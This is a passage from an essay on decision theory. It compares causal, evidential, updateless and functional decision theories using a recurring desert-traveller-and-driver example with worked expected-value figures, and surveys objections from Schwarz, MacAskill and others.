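Dai soon revised the theory, and *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes both versions. In the first, the agent chooses only an answer to the input she has received. In the second, she chooses the best complete mapping from inputs to answers, then gives the answer it assigns to her input. Suppose two copies of an agent receive the labels 1 and 2, and win a prize only if one answers A and the other B. A complete mapping can assign A to 1 and B to 2, but a copy that considers only its own answer has no reason to prefer either letter.

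An observation never removes a world from the sum, but the agent can still use it, because a policy can assign different acts to different observations. In one of Dai's examples, an urn starts with five red balls and five white ones, and the agent has to give the probability that the next ball drawn will be red. More accurate forecasts score better. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red balls among those left. If the first ball is red, the agent should say 4/9 for the next, which is also the probability given by Bayes' theorem.

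For the traveller in the desert, the worlds differ in whether the driver reads her correctly, which has a prior probability of 0.99. If her policy is to pay, a correct reading gets her a rescue worth $1,000,000 for $1,000, and a mistake leaves her in the desert with nothing. If her policy is to refuse, only a mistake gets her to town. The two policies are worth

- paying: 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010
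- refusing: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

She should therefore pay even if her *w* is zero and nobody else will ever use the road. Paying is better as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

### What later travellers add to the sum

Later offers affect the sum through *U*(*i*, π). If the traveller cares about other people, the value of each world includes *w* × $1,000,000 for every later traveller the driver rescues in that world.

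Suppose he will meet one more person and will treat that person according to the notebook entry on the traveller. If her policy is to pay, there is a 0.99 probability that the entry records her as someone who would pay. If her policy is to refuse, that probability is 0.01. A policy of paying therefore raises the chance of the other person's rescue by 0.98, which is worth *w* × $980,000. At the cash machine, a plain yes in the notebook gave her no reason to pay under either CDT or EDT, but from the earlier standpoint, neither her own rescue nor the notebook entry is settled yet.

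An observed response works the other way. Suppose the driver decides about our traveller by reading her face, but will decide about ten later people from the familiar record of 89 payers in 97. At the cash machine, the gap between an estimate of 91% and one of 90% was worth a tenth of a rescue. But if her policy is to refuse, he will usually leave her in the desert and never see her refuse, so his estimate will stay at 90/99. His average estimate is then

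- if her policy is to pay: 0.99 × 91% + 0.01 × 90.91% = 90.999%
- if her policy is to refuse: 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 90.91% = 90.9%.

The gap is only about a tenth of a percentage point.

| How the driver judges later travellers | What paying adds for them, judged at the cash machine | What paying adds for them, judged as a policy |
|---|---|---|
| By his notebook entry on her (one later traveller) | 0 | *w* × $980,000 |
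| By his record of who paid (ten later travellers) | *w* × $100,000 | *w* × $9,909 |

In this example, judging by policy gives the modelled response more weight and the observed response less. Neither change affects what she should do, because paying already leaves her $979,010 better off on average. Later offers can change whether an agent should adopt a policy only if she has less at stake herself or would lose by adopting it.

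### A version that uses only causes

Under UDT, a predictor's model matters because its output depends logically on what the agent's algorithm would do. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, reaches similar conclusions using only causes. He takes a policy to be something physical, such as a pattern of neurons, that existed before the predictor examined the agent and that causes both the prediction and her act. To assess an act *a*, she supposes that she is the kind of agent who does *a* in this problem and works out what that would have caused. The value of the act is

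EU(*a*) = Σₒ Cr(*o* | do(πₐ)) × *U*(*o*).

Here πₐ is the policy of doing *a* in this problem, *o* is a possible outcome and Cr is the agent's degree of belief. The "do" means she imagines setting the policy directly and holds fixed everything the policy doesn't affect. A follower of CDT can use the same formula, but she sets the act instead of the policy.

Barnett's theory lets Susan smoke because her policy does not cause the lesion. But he admits that a lesion affecting how she made decisions might count as part of her policy, and he worries that any line between the lesion and the policy would be arbitrary.

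Barnett's account of policies also limits how much resemblance between agents can matter. Suppose a professor writes a precise decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two graduate students each build an agent that follows it. Barnett identifies both agents' policy with the writing on the whiteboard, so each agent should choose as if choosing for both. If the professor had only asked the students to use their favourite decision theory, and they happened to pick the same one, the agents would have separate policies with no causal connection. Each agent should then treat the other's choice as fixed.

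By the same reasoning, two travellers who learned their rule about promises word for word from one teacher might share a policy in Barnett's sense. If they worked out the same rule separately, the next traveller's rescue would not depend on this traveller's policy. Under UDT, the rescue could depend on that policy in both cases, because Dai counts a computation as the agent's own if it is bound to give the same answer.

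### When the agent can see the money

Most supporters of EDT part company with policy theorists over the transparent Newcomb problem, in which the agent sees what is in both boxes before she chooses. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicts that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that box full. A policy of leaving the $1,000 if the second box is full, and taking it if the box is empty, is worth

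0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

A policy of always taking both boxes is worth

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The agent should therefore take the visible $1,000,000 and leave the $1,000. The traveller is in much the same position at the cash machine, since she too has already benefited from the prediction.

Schwarz does not dispute the figures. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he says that taking both boxes is the rational choice here because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though most people who do it leave with only $1,000. Greene takes the same pattern as a reason to look for a theory that recommends one box in both versions of the problem. They disagree about whether a record of success is a reason to make the choice or only a reason to be the kind of person who makes it.

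### Paying after the coin lands tails

In the transparent problem, an agent who leaves the $1,000 at least has $1,000,000 in front of her. Nesov's counterfactual mugging, with its $100 request after tails and its $10,000 after heads for those who would have paid, takes away that consolation. If the predictor is perfect, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying remains the better policy as long as the predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time.

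But the coin has already landed tails when the predictor asks for the money. The agent would have received the $10,000 if it had landed heads, and she knows that it did not. If she pays, she loses $100 and no actual person gains $10,000. She should refuse under both CDT and EDT, although, according to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, followers of either theory would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand to pay. Under UDT, the heads world keeps its weight of one half even after she sees tails. *Another attempt to explain UDT* notes that her decision logically affects both worlds by assumption, so learning which one she is in changes nothing.

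The same structure can arise without anyone announcing a prediction. In a card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice draws a High or Low card at random and may show it. To put figures on the game, suppose that someone who understands how she thinks then states a probability *p* that her card is High, and that she loses $100 × *p*². Showing a Low card would lose her nothing. But if she always showed Low cards, a hidden card would have to be High, so she would lose $100 on each High card, or $50 a game on average. If she never showed a card, *p* would be one half and she would lose $25 every time. So her best policy is to hide even a Low card, which costs her $25, because the same policy would have saved her $75 if she had drawn a High one.

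Barnett argues for paying in his own version of the mugging, with a $5 price and a $1,000,000 prize. He considers a swindler who keeps tossing the coin until it lands tails and then asks for the money. An agent with a good policy would refuse, because the swindler never risks having to pay out. The original predictor does take that risk, but Barnett concedes that he has no compelling argument for paying it. He bases his case on the hitchhiker, who gets out of the desert only because she will still pay once she is safe.

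### A rule she never adopted

Gauthier and McClennen had in mind people who form a disposition or make a plan and then act on it. The traveller may have done neither. Perhaps she had never thought about promises to strangers, and the driver simply saw what she would do.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts that someone who foresees the prediction should bind herself to take one box if she can. Binding turns her later self into something like an automaton, which carries out the plan without deciding anything. But an agent who has not bound herself still has a decision to make when she faces the boxes, and Schwarz does not think she can rationally leave the $1,000. By the same reasoning, the fact that it would have been wise for the traveller to bind herself in the desert is not enough reason for her to pay.

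Barnett would reply that she doesn't need to have adopted a policy. For him, a policy just pairs each decision problem with an act, so an agent who is free to choose the act is also free to choose between policies that differ in that act. The driver was trying to find out how she would choose in town, and he would have done so whether or not she had made a resolution about it.

He agrees that an agent should not act as if she had made a commitment when she may not have. For example, someone is considering a $600 gym membership that is worth $550 to her. People who registered in advance get $100 off, but she can't remember whether she registered. The best plan would have been to register and then join. If the probability that she registered is *p*, joining now is worth $100*p* − $50 to her, so she should not join if *p* is below one half. Barnett's theory gives this answer because her choice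 now does not affect whether she registered. Likewise, if the driver had looked for a signed pledge instead of reading the agent's face, how she would choose in town would not have affected her rescue, and she would have no policy reason to pay.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes a compromise: an agent could pay as a way of "cooperating with [her] past self", and treat this as separate from the considerations that decision theory deals with. A follower of CDT could accept that, much as she can accept that she should keep promises. But it would then be a further value, and an agent who didn't hold it would have no reason to pay.

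Schwarz also doubts that people who take one box do better in general. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, which gives $1,000 to those who would take one box in Newcomb's problem and $1,001,000 to those who would take both. Schwarz thinks the demon is no more far-fetched than the original predictor, so without more information about the world we can't say which disposition is better.

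The policy formula can take this into account. If the agent will face one of the two problems and both predictors are perfect, she should take one box in Newcomb's problem as long as the chance of meeting the demon instead is below a threshold slightly under one half. A reader of Schwarz's post argued that the demon is much less likely than Newcomb's predictor, because people often decide whether to trust others by judging their character. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other, so everyday trust may not be a Newcomb problem. The formula doesn't settle which problem is more likely, because it takes the prior probability of each as an input.

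### How much she should forget

Policy theorists disagree about how far back an agent should go when she chooses from the point of view she had before her observations. She could go back to just before the coin landed, to her childhood, or to a point when she knew nothing at all.

| Theory | What the agent assesses | Her standpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier's constrained maximization | Dispositions | Before she deals with people who may detect her disposition |
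| McClennen's resolute choice | Plans | When she adopts the plan |
| Dai's UDT | Answers, or mappings from inputs to answers | Her prior, before any input |
| Barnett's theory | Policies, as physical causes | Her present beliefs, minus what she has observed since her policy formed |

In 2010, Christopher Meacham proposed judging complete strategies by the beliefs an agent ought to have with no evidence. Barnett objects that the hard cases call for an earlier point in time, and that an agent who throws away all her evidence may lose information she needs.

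In the mugging, whether the agent should pay can depend on when she is taken to choose her policy. With a perfect predictor, paying is the better policy if the prior probability of heads is above about 1%. Before the toss, that probability is 50%, so she should pay, but after she learns the coin landed tails, it is zero, so she should refuse. If she chose much earlier, she would also have to consider other beings she might meet, including one that gives $10,000 to people who would refuse. If that being seemed more likely than Nesov's predictor, refusing could be the better policy.

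The argument depends on a point of view she may never have had, that of knowing the terms of the bargain but not how the coin landed, because the predictor tells her both at once. If the predictor replaced the coin with the question of whether the hundredth digit of pi is even, someone who had memorised the digits as a child would have to set aside something she has known for most of her life. *Embedded Agency* raises the related problem that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, which real people can't do.

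Barnett's rule is at least definite. The agent should treat as open everything she has observed between forming her policy and acting. But if a person's way of deciding was settled when she was twenty, then on a literal reading she should treat everything she has observed since as open, which is a lot to set aside for a $100 decision. She could avoid this by going back only to when the predictor examined her, but she would then need a reason to stop there.

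The problem of standpoints counts against paying in the mugging much more than it counts against paying the driver. The traveller really was in the desert, understood the bargain, and did not yet know whether the driver would take her. Paying is the better policy from any standpoint where she knows the terms but not his decision, as long as she thinks he has more than about a 50.03% chance of correctly predicting whether she will pay.

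### Gains that only a counterfactual self receives

Someone could follow policies in some of these cases and not in others. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, an agent who takes one box will probably get $1,000,000. The traveller who pays is alive in town because the driver foresaw that she would pay. But in the mugging, the agent who pays after tails gets nothing in return, either then or later.

One way to distinguish the cases is to check whether an agent who has carried out her policy is better off than if she had never had it. Gauthier used a roughly similar test in a 1994 paper on assurances and threats. The traveller passes easily, because she paid only $1,000 for a rescue worth $1,000,000. The agent who pays after tails fails, because she would have $100 more if her policy had been to refuse. Her only justification is that the policy was a good bet before the toss.

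Whether a good bet is enough may depend on what she values. *SUDT*, an online post, sets out a simplified updateless theory in which the agent values what happens in every possible world. One reader proposed an agent who cares only about the world she is in. Once she has seen tails, the sum favors refusing, because nothing that would have happened after heads matters to her. The post's author replied that a decision theory should take the agent's values as given, and agreed that this agent should refuse. But the author also imagined being a merely possible person who could still affect the real world, and did not think such a person would stop caring about it.

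We can measure this with a weight like *w*. Suppose that, after seeing tails, the agent values a dollar for the self who would have seen heads at *v* times a dollar for herself. She should pay if

0.5 × *v* × $10,000 > 0.5 × $100,

which means that *v* must be above 0.01. Under the standard policy rule, *v* is 1. An agent with a *v* of zero can still pay the driver, because her own rescue really happened.

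One can also defend paying by questioning whether the agent knows that the coin landed tails. If she may be a simulation, as in Neal's exception for near-perfect predictors, the real coin may have landed heads. Suppose that the predictor runs one simulation after heads and none after tails, and that she gives each possibility an even chance. If the simulation cares about the real person's money, paying is worth $4,950 on average even under CDT, which matches the policy calculation. But the two do not match in general. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves that, in at least one simple problem, no theory of self-locating belief that meets certain conditions would lead a follower of CDT to the best advance policy.

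In later offers, real people can take the place of the self who would have seen heads. If the predictor later tosses coins for strangers and uses its model of her to forecast what they would do, about half of those coins will land heads. The strangers whose coins land heads will either receive the $10,000 or miss out on it, and how much they count depends on her *w*.

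## Treating the choice as the output of a shared computation

A predictor with an accurate model of someone computes what she will do, and she computes the same thing when she decides. Yudkowsky and Soares based FDT on this shared computation. For our traveller at the cash machine, the driver's offers to people she will never meet can also depend on it.

### From two calculators to a driver

The two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 because they do the same calculation. They don't need a common origin. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if humans and aliens each discovered arithmetic and built calculators on different sides of the universe, the answers would still match. If one calculator sometimes makes errors, or a predictor has only a rough model, the connection is weaker but still exists.

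Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a scribe in Paris who copies down whatever one of the calculators shows. If the sum came out differently, the display would change and so would her note. The note depends causally on the calculator, and they treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. But if the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other. Had the scribe bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

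A driver who sees the traveller pay is in the scribe's position, so followers of both FDT and CDT count his response. A follower of FDT also counts the notebook, which is like the second calculator. But if people from her town tend to pay their debts for reasons unrelated to how she decides, she ignores the connection between their payments and hers, which is like the one between the two pink calculators.

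*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes FDT as a generalisation of UDT and the successor to timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky published in 2010. Yudkowsky had already argued that a predictor differs from a lesion like Susan's, even by CDT's own causal standards. He imagined a follower of CDT who could bind herself in advance. She would bind herself to take one box before the predictor made its forecast, because that would cause it to fill the box, but she would not bind herself to give up smoking, because that would do nothing for her health.

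### Setting the output instead of the act

Let *x* be what an agent has observed, *P* her beliefs, *G* a graph of what depends on what, and *V* how good things turn out by her own values. Under CDT, she should choose the act *a* with the highest value of

E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*).

As in Barnett's formula, "do" marks what she imagines setting directly, which here is her act. Under FDT, she should choose the act with the highest value of

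E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)).

Here FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) stands for the output of her decision procedure, given her beliefs, her graph and her observations. She imagines the procedure returning *a*, and lets everything that depends on that output change too. Soares and Levinstein summarize this as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." She can refer to the output before she knows what it is, just as someone can write "the sum of these numbers" before adding them up.

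The equations also differ in how they use observations. A follower of CDT who sees that she is in town considers only possibilities in which she is in town. A follower of FDT uses the observation to identify which output she is setting, here the output for people who have arrived safely. She doesn't hold her arrival fixed, because the driver's decision to take her depended on that output. She therefore pays him, and she also leaves the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem, as she would under UDT.

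Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single act. They leave it out of their equation for simplicity, because as far as they can tell it matters only in some problems with several agents. Dai's two copies face such a problem, since they need different answers for labels 1 and 2. Many like-minded travellers on the same road could face another, for example if the driver needed only one of them to pay.

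### The driver's graph, arrow by arrow

To keep the traveller's own rescue out of the calculation, suppose a sandstorm was coming and the driver would have taken her to town whatever he thought of her. She promised him $1,000, and he will see whether she pays. He will later meet four more people: Omar, Lena, Pavel and Ruth.

The graph starts with the output of her procedure for someone who is safe in town and has promised to pay. One arrow runs from that output to her act. Another runs from her act to what the driver learns, because he will add her answer to his record of 97 people. A third runs from what he learns to his offer to Omar, whom he will judge by the record.

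In the desert, the driver asked the traveller about promises and wrote in a notebook whether she would pay. His forecasts are 99% accurate because he works through people's reasoning much as they do. The graph therefore has an arrow from the output of her procedure to his forecast, and another from the forecast to his offer to Lena. He will rescue Lena only if he predicted that the traveller would pay. No arrow runs from the traveller's act to the notebook, because he filled it in before they set off.

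Pavel reasons exactly as she does and will face the same bargain. The driver will predict his choice from his face, again with 99% accuracy. Arrows run from the output of her procedure to the choice Pavel would make, and from that choice to the driver's forecast and offer.

Ruth comes from the same part of the country but makes up her mind quite differently. According to the motoring club's figures, the chance that Ruth would pay is one percentage point higher if our traveller pays. This is only a correlation, so no arrow connects them.

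| Later traveller | Link to our traveller's payment | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | The driver's record of who paid | *w* × $10,000 | *w* × $10,000 | *w* × $10,000 |
| Lena | The notebook's forecast of our traveller | 0 | *w* × $980,000 | *w* × $980,000 |
| Pavel | The same reasoning | 0 | *w* × $980,000 | *w* × $980,000 |
| Ruth | The same part of the country | 0 | *w* × $9,800 | 0 |

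A follower of CDT follows the arrows out of the act, so she reaches only Omar. A follower of FDT starts at the output and reaches Lena and Pavel as well. A follower of EDT counts all four people without using the arrows, because paying would be good news about each of them, assuming she hasn't already worked out what she will do. With these numbers, the traveller should pay if her *w* is above 0.1 under CDT, or above about 0.0005 under FDT or EDT.

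EDT and FDT give different values for Lena's row if we remove the sandstorm, so that the driver rescues only people he expects to pay. The traveller then knows from her rescue what is written in the notebook, so the row falls to zero under EDT but stays at *w* × $980,000 under FDT. Omar's row falls to about *w* × $990 under FDT, for the same reason that the driver's record counted for less when we judged by policy. FDT and CDT therefore give an observed response the same weight only when the agent's procedure doesn't affect whether she gets to make the choice.

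In this graph, a shared upbringing can only affect which procedure controls what each person does. Soares and Levinstein point out that a decision procedure is a fixed function, so nothing in a person's brain or history can change its output for a given input. They discuss a lesion that makes some people more likely to fire a gun automatically, whatever they would have concluded by deliberating. A follower of FDT ignores the cases in which her deliberation has no control. If there were a 50% chance that Pavel would act by reflex, whether paying or refusing, our traveller's procedure could affect what Pavel does only half the time, and Pavel's row would fall to *w* × $490,000.

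### A single ride with a history

A driver may have learned from many earlier faces how people's expressions relate to their later conduct, without having a notebook or knowing anyone who reasons exactly as the traveller does. Abram Demski, a researcher who works on theories of this kind, describes such cases in terms of "logical time". One thing comes later than another in logical time if it depends on how the other turns out, whichever happens first by the clock. For example, a chess player considers moving her bishop, plays the game forward in her head, sees that she would lose, and leaves the bishop where it is. The imagined game comes before her real move in logical time, even though nobody ever plays it.

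Predicting someone means trying to reach a point after her choice in logical time. The driver can do this by looking at cases that are easier to work out, such as people who resemble her, or the same bargain between people who have had less time to think. These cases then serve as earlier rounds of a game that she and the driver play only once. In principle, two players who thought like this could cooperate in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma by using tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

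This would give the traveller a reason to pay that resembles the one she would have in a repeated game. If reasoning like hers leads to refusal at the cash machine, it probably led to refusal in the cases the driver learned from, and he will be warier of everyone who seems to reason that way, even if he never sees what she does.

But logical time is an informal aid to intuition and adds nothing formal to an account of logical dependence. It also brings in a well-known problem with repeated games, which is that almost any pattern of play can be stable if the game goes on indefinitely (the folk theorem). Drivers stopping and travellers paying is a stable pattern, but so is drivers never stopping and travellers being unwilling to pay, because neither side gains by changing alone. The two sides may also disagree about which simpler cases count as earlier rounds. The comparison explains how a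 single payment could be part of a valuable pattern, but it doesn't show that travellers and drivers will settle on that pattern.

### If the computation had come out differently

A procedure's output for a given input is as fixed as the answer to a sum. If the traveller's procedure returns "pay", there is no possible world in which it returns "refuse" for the same input. But to compare her options under FDT, she has to suppose each output in turn. One of these suppositions is logically impossible, and there is no accepted account of what would follow from it.

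Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They considered letting the agent imagine that she used some other procedure, which is at least possible. But the driver forecast the procedure she really uses. To keep his forecasts accurate, she would have to imagine that everyone who predicts her procedure gets the other procedure's answer, which raises the original problem again. They find it somewhat reassuring that mathematicians reason easily about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably impossible. But the mathematicians don't know which, while a follower of FDT may be almost certain what her procedure will return and still have to imagine it returning something else.

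In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz notes that mathematicians also suppose falsehoods when they prove something by contradiction, and that anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if the traveller's procedure returned "refuse", the next traveller would be both rescued and left behind. Schwarz adds that someone who makes such a supposition while remaining certain of arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities. Logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has settled them, partly answers this complaint, but it doesn't by itself determine which arrows the traveller should draw.

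He also asks whether, if the procedure gave a different answer to one problem, we should hold its answers to other problems fixed. This question matters more for later offers, because the next traveller may have promised $900 instead of $1,000, or may have promised to post a cheque. Suppose our traveller's procedure refused to hand over $1,000. If it would then also refuse to hand over $900, her decision bears on nearly everyone who reasons as she does. Otherwise, it bears only on people in exactly her position, and there may not be any.

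MacAskill is even more pessimistic in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. When he tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he has to change mathematics so much that the laws of nature change too, and the resulting world has no atoms and nothing of value. He calls FDT a "promissory note" until someone explains what its suppositions mean.

Soares and Levinstein accept that they have no full theory here. They go ahead because they think what should change is clear in each of their examples, and because any acceptable theory would make copies of the same function change together. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise assume that the agent already has the right graph. They say that how to learn such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

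The problem was still open in 2026. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay from the blog Bentham's Bulldog, argues that every recommendation under FDT depends on such a supposition, so FDT makes no recommendations if there is no fact about what would follow. One reader replied that causal graphs have almost the same problem, since the usual definition of a causal intervention is circular. Another asked whether there is any fact about which possible world is closest to ours, as Lewis's account of causation requires.

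These replies are fair on definitions, but causal arrows have a practical advantage because people can test them. If travellers tossed coins to decide whether to pay, we could see whether payment affects the driver's later offers. But nobody can make a procedure return a different answer to the same question and see what else changes. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the computer scientist Judea Pearl has given a compelling account of how to learn causal structure, and that nothing similar exists for other kinds of subjunctive dependence.

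Schwarz wonders why we shouldn't simply suppose that the agent is the kind of person who would pay in this situation. This supposition is possible, because such people exist, and it resembles Barnett's proposal. In our example, it would keep the link to Lena, since the driver wrote his notebook after studying what kind of person our traveller is. But it would drop the link to Pavel, because it is a supposition about the traveller alone. Giving up impossible suppositions could therefore preserve links that depend on a modelled response but not those that depend on resemblance.

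### How alike two procedures must be

Pavel was an easy case because he reasoned exactly as our traveller does. Yudkowsky and Soares describe another easy case, in which ten people each decide whether to spend $1,000 to get to a polling booth, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they all follow FDT and know that the others do too, each should see that the others will reason as she does, and should vote for her own sake.

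But the output in FDT's equation belongs to one set of beliefs, one graph and one set of observations, so two travellers who both follow FDT but have different beliefs are, strictly speaking, setting different outputs. For either to treat the other's choice as depending on their own, FDT needs a notion of similarity between procedures. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge this need and say that nobody has yet worked out such a notion. The 2026 essay makes the same point about predictors. Its author sees no answer, unless the predictor runs an exact simulation, to what the predictor would have predicted if the agent's procedure had returned something else.

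MacAskill doubts that there is a fact of the matter about whether two machines are running even exactly the same computation. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. The calculator is doing the same sum in another notation if a minus sign means "positive" in that country, but working out something different if it means "negative". MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves settles which description is right. With enough freedom of interpretation, some process in the American economy might also count as running the agent's procedure, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

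A reader of the 2026 essay proposed that two procedures are linked if knowing what one returns helps to work out what the other returns. The foreign calculator passes this test, whatever its minus sign means. The reader imagined a twin whose reasoning is written in a language that swaps capital and small letters. Since the translation provably never changes what anyone does, each twin can deduce that if she cooperates, the other will too.

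This handles differences of notation well, but it doesn't help much with someone who read some of the same books as our traveller and argues about promises in roughly the same way, because his answer can't be proved from hers. If the test also allowed merely probable inferences, Ruth would pass as well, and FDT would lose its main difference from EDT.

The traveller could instead be unsure whether a stranger is like Pavel. If she thought there was a 1% chance that the stranger reasoned exactly as she does, and that otherwise her procedure had no bearing on him, his rescue would add *w* × $9,800 to the value of paying. This works only if there is a fact about whether he reasons as she does, which MacAskill denies.

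He also objects that FDT makes too much depend on small differences. A predictor might use a simple physical sign or an elaborate model of the agent, and many cases lie in between. If the prediction starts to depend on the agent's choice at some definite point in that range, a tiny change could reverse what the agent should do. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the dependence weakens gradually as the model becomes less accurate. But they don't say how quickly it weakens, and our traveller would need to know that to work out how much weight to give Lena's rescue.

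Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders of FDT could accept that an agent should take both boxes when the predictor bases its prediction on something like nationality. MacAskill thinks this gives up much of FDT's original appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. The concession is less of a problem in the desert case. If a driver rescues everyone from a certain region and nobody else, refusing to pay him does no harm to later travellers, provided he never hears of it.

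### Acts that look worse with the facts in view

Even if someone solved these problems, Schwarz and MacAskill would reject many of FDT's recommendations. In MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it had predicted she would take the right box and so had put the bomb in the left.

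Under FDT, she should take the left-hand box. If her procedure returned "left", the simulation would almost certainly have gone left too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100. Going right would be better only if she valued her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill finds this recommendation far less plausible than anything CDT or EDT recommends. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which holds that an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best one.

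A selfish traveller who pays the driver also violates this principle, since she knows that paying leaves her $1,000 poorer and gets her nothing in return. Anyone who thinks she should pay must therefore reject the principle. But it doesn't clearly apply to a traveller who pays for the sake of Lena and Pavel, because she isn't certain how they will fare. It would apply if Lena were the only one left to meet and the traveller saw in the notebook that the driver had wrongly forecast a refusal. Paying would then cost $1,000 and could not help Lena. She might still have to pay under FDT if the driver had been forecasting what she would do after reading that entry.

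Defenders usually reply that people who follow FDT very rarely face such situations. Almost nobody who would take the left-hand box ever finds a bomb in it. Schwarz agrees that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average than selfish followers of CDT. But he would rather compare how the two groups do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came to face them, and he thinks followers of CDT usually do better on that test. Each side's measure favours its own theory, and *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse.

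Soares and Levinstein try to show that followers of CDT also choose acts they know will turn out worse. Death tells a woman that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted where she will be, and his predictions are always right. She can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping death would be worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501, so she comes out $500 ahead. Wherever Death is, she would do better in either city than on the mountain, so under CDT she should not climb. But she knows that Death will be in whichever city she chooses and that she will get nothing there. Under both FDT and EDT, she climbs. Levinstein and Soares (2020) published a later version of the paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*. According to the 2026 essay, Levinstein does not adopt FDT.

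Schwarz discussed a more realistic case with a reader of his post. Three pilots with the same data vote on whether to fly on or divert, and the plane follows the majority. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray has affected one of the pilots, in which case it would be better to divert. A pilot's vote makes a difference only if the other two disagree, which would suggest that a ray has struck. By causal reasoning, each pilot seems to have reason to vote for diverting, so the plane will never reach its destination. Schwarz's intuition was that they should vote to fly on. He found the case perplexing at first glance and remarked that it seemed relatively easy to set up.

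His own main counterexample, Procreation, concerns people who reason alike. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the son would probably not have been born. Under FDT he should therefore have children, while a follower of CDT can stay childless and be happier.

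A defender called Heighn replied that Procreation is unfair to FDT and that the man's options don't include following CDT. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* answers that people who follow CDT still end up better off. Yudkowsky and Soares claim success for FDT only in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Another reader argued that the father can't have faced the same choice, because his own existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz replied that the man needs only some reason to believe that his father did.

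A similar case can arise in the desert. Suppose the driver judges people only by his record. Of the 97 people he had driven before our traveller, 89 paid, including one who reasoned exactly as she does. She is selfish and already safe, and he will never make another trip. If her procedure returned "refuse", that earlier traveller would have refused too, and her chance of rescue would have been 89/99 instead of 90/99. Under FDT, paying is therefore still better by about $9,200 on average. Neither CDT nor EDT gives her a reason to pay. Barnett's theory doesn't either, unless she and the earlier traveller got their rule from the same source.

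Schwarz thinks there is a better way to get people to cooperate. If he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would have it follow CDT and care about others. This works when two prisoners must decide whether to confess, because each one's silence directly shortens the other's sentence. It also works for Omar, whose chances improve when our traveller pays. But however much she cares about Lena and Pavel, nothing she does at the cash machine can cause their rescue. If the driver had only them left to meet, a follower of CDT would need some other reason to pay, such as wanting to keep her word or wanting the driver to have his $1,000.

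## When the effect on later offers changes the decision

A traveller can count later people's chances differently under each theory and still make the same choice, because those chances change her decision only if they outweigh the reasons she already has. The examples below borrow Parfit's desert, Newcomb's boxes and Nesov's coin, but the later offers and most of the figures are invented, and the numbers are small enough to check by hand.

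### A traveller with her own life at stake

Suppose the driver reads our traveller's face with 99% accuracy and will judge ten later people by his record of 89 payers in 97. Under UDT and FDT, a policy of paying gains her $979,010 and adds only *w* × $9,909 for later travellers. Only harm to later travellers could reverse the decision, and even at *w* = 1 her policy would have to deprive them of nearly one rescue in total.

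Under CDT, a selfish traveller would refuse to pay at the cash machine. But a traveller who also cares about the ten later people values their better chances at *w* × $100,000. If *w* is 0.02, that is $2,000, so she should pay the $1,000 under CDT as well as EDT.

This change of mind also makes her much more likely to be rescued, because the driver tries to predict whether she will pay in town. A woman with a *w* of 0.02 will pay, so he picks her up 99% of the time instead of 1%, and her own expected payoff rises from $10,000 to $989,010. She can't get this benefit by resolving in the desert to care about strangers, just as Parfit's man couldn't resolve to keep his promise. But if she already cares, even slightly, Schwarz's recipe of following CDT and caring about others works very well for her.

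Caring about later travellers gives her a reason to pay in town only because the driver will see whether she pays and judge them by it. If he judged them by his notebook instead, she would have no such reason, and he would usually leave her behind.

### A mugging with a poor prize

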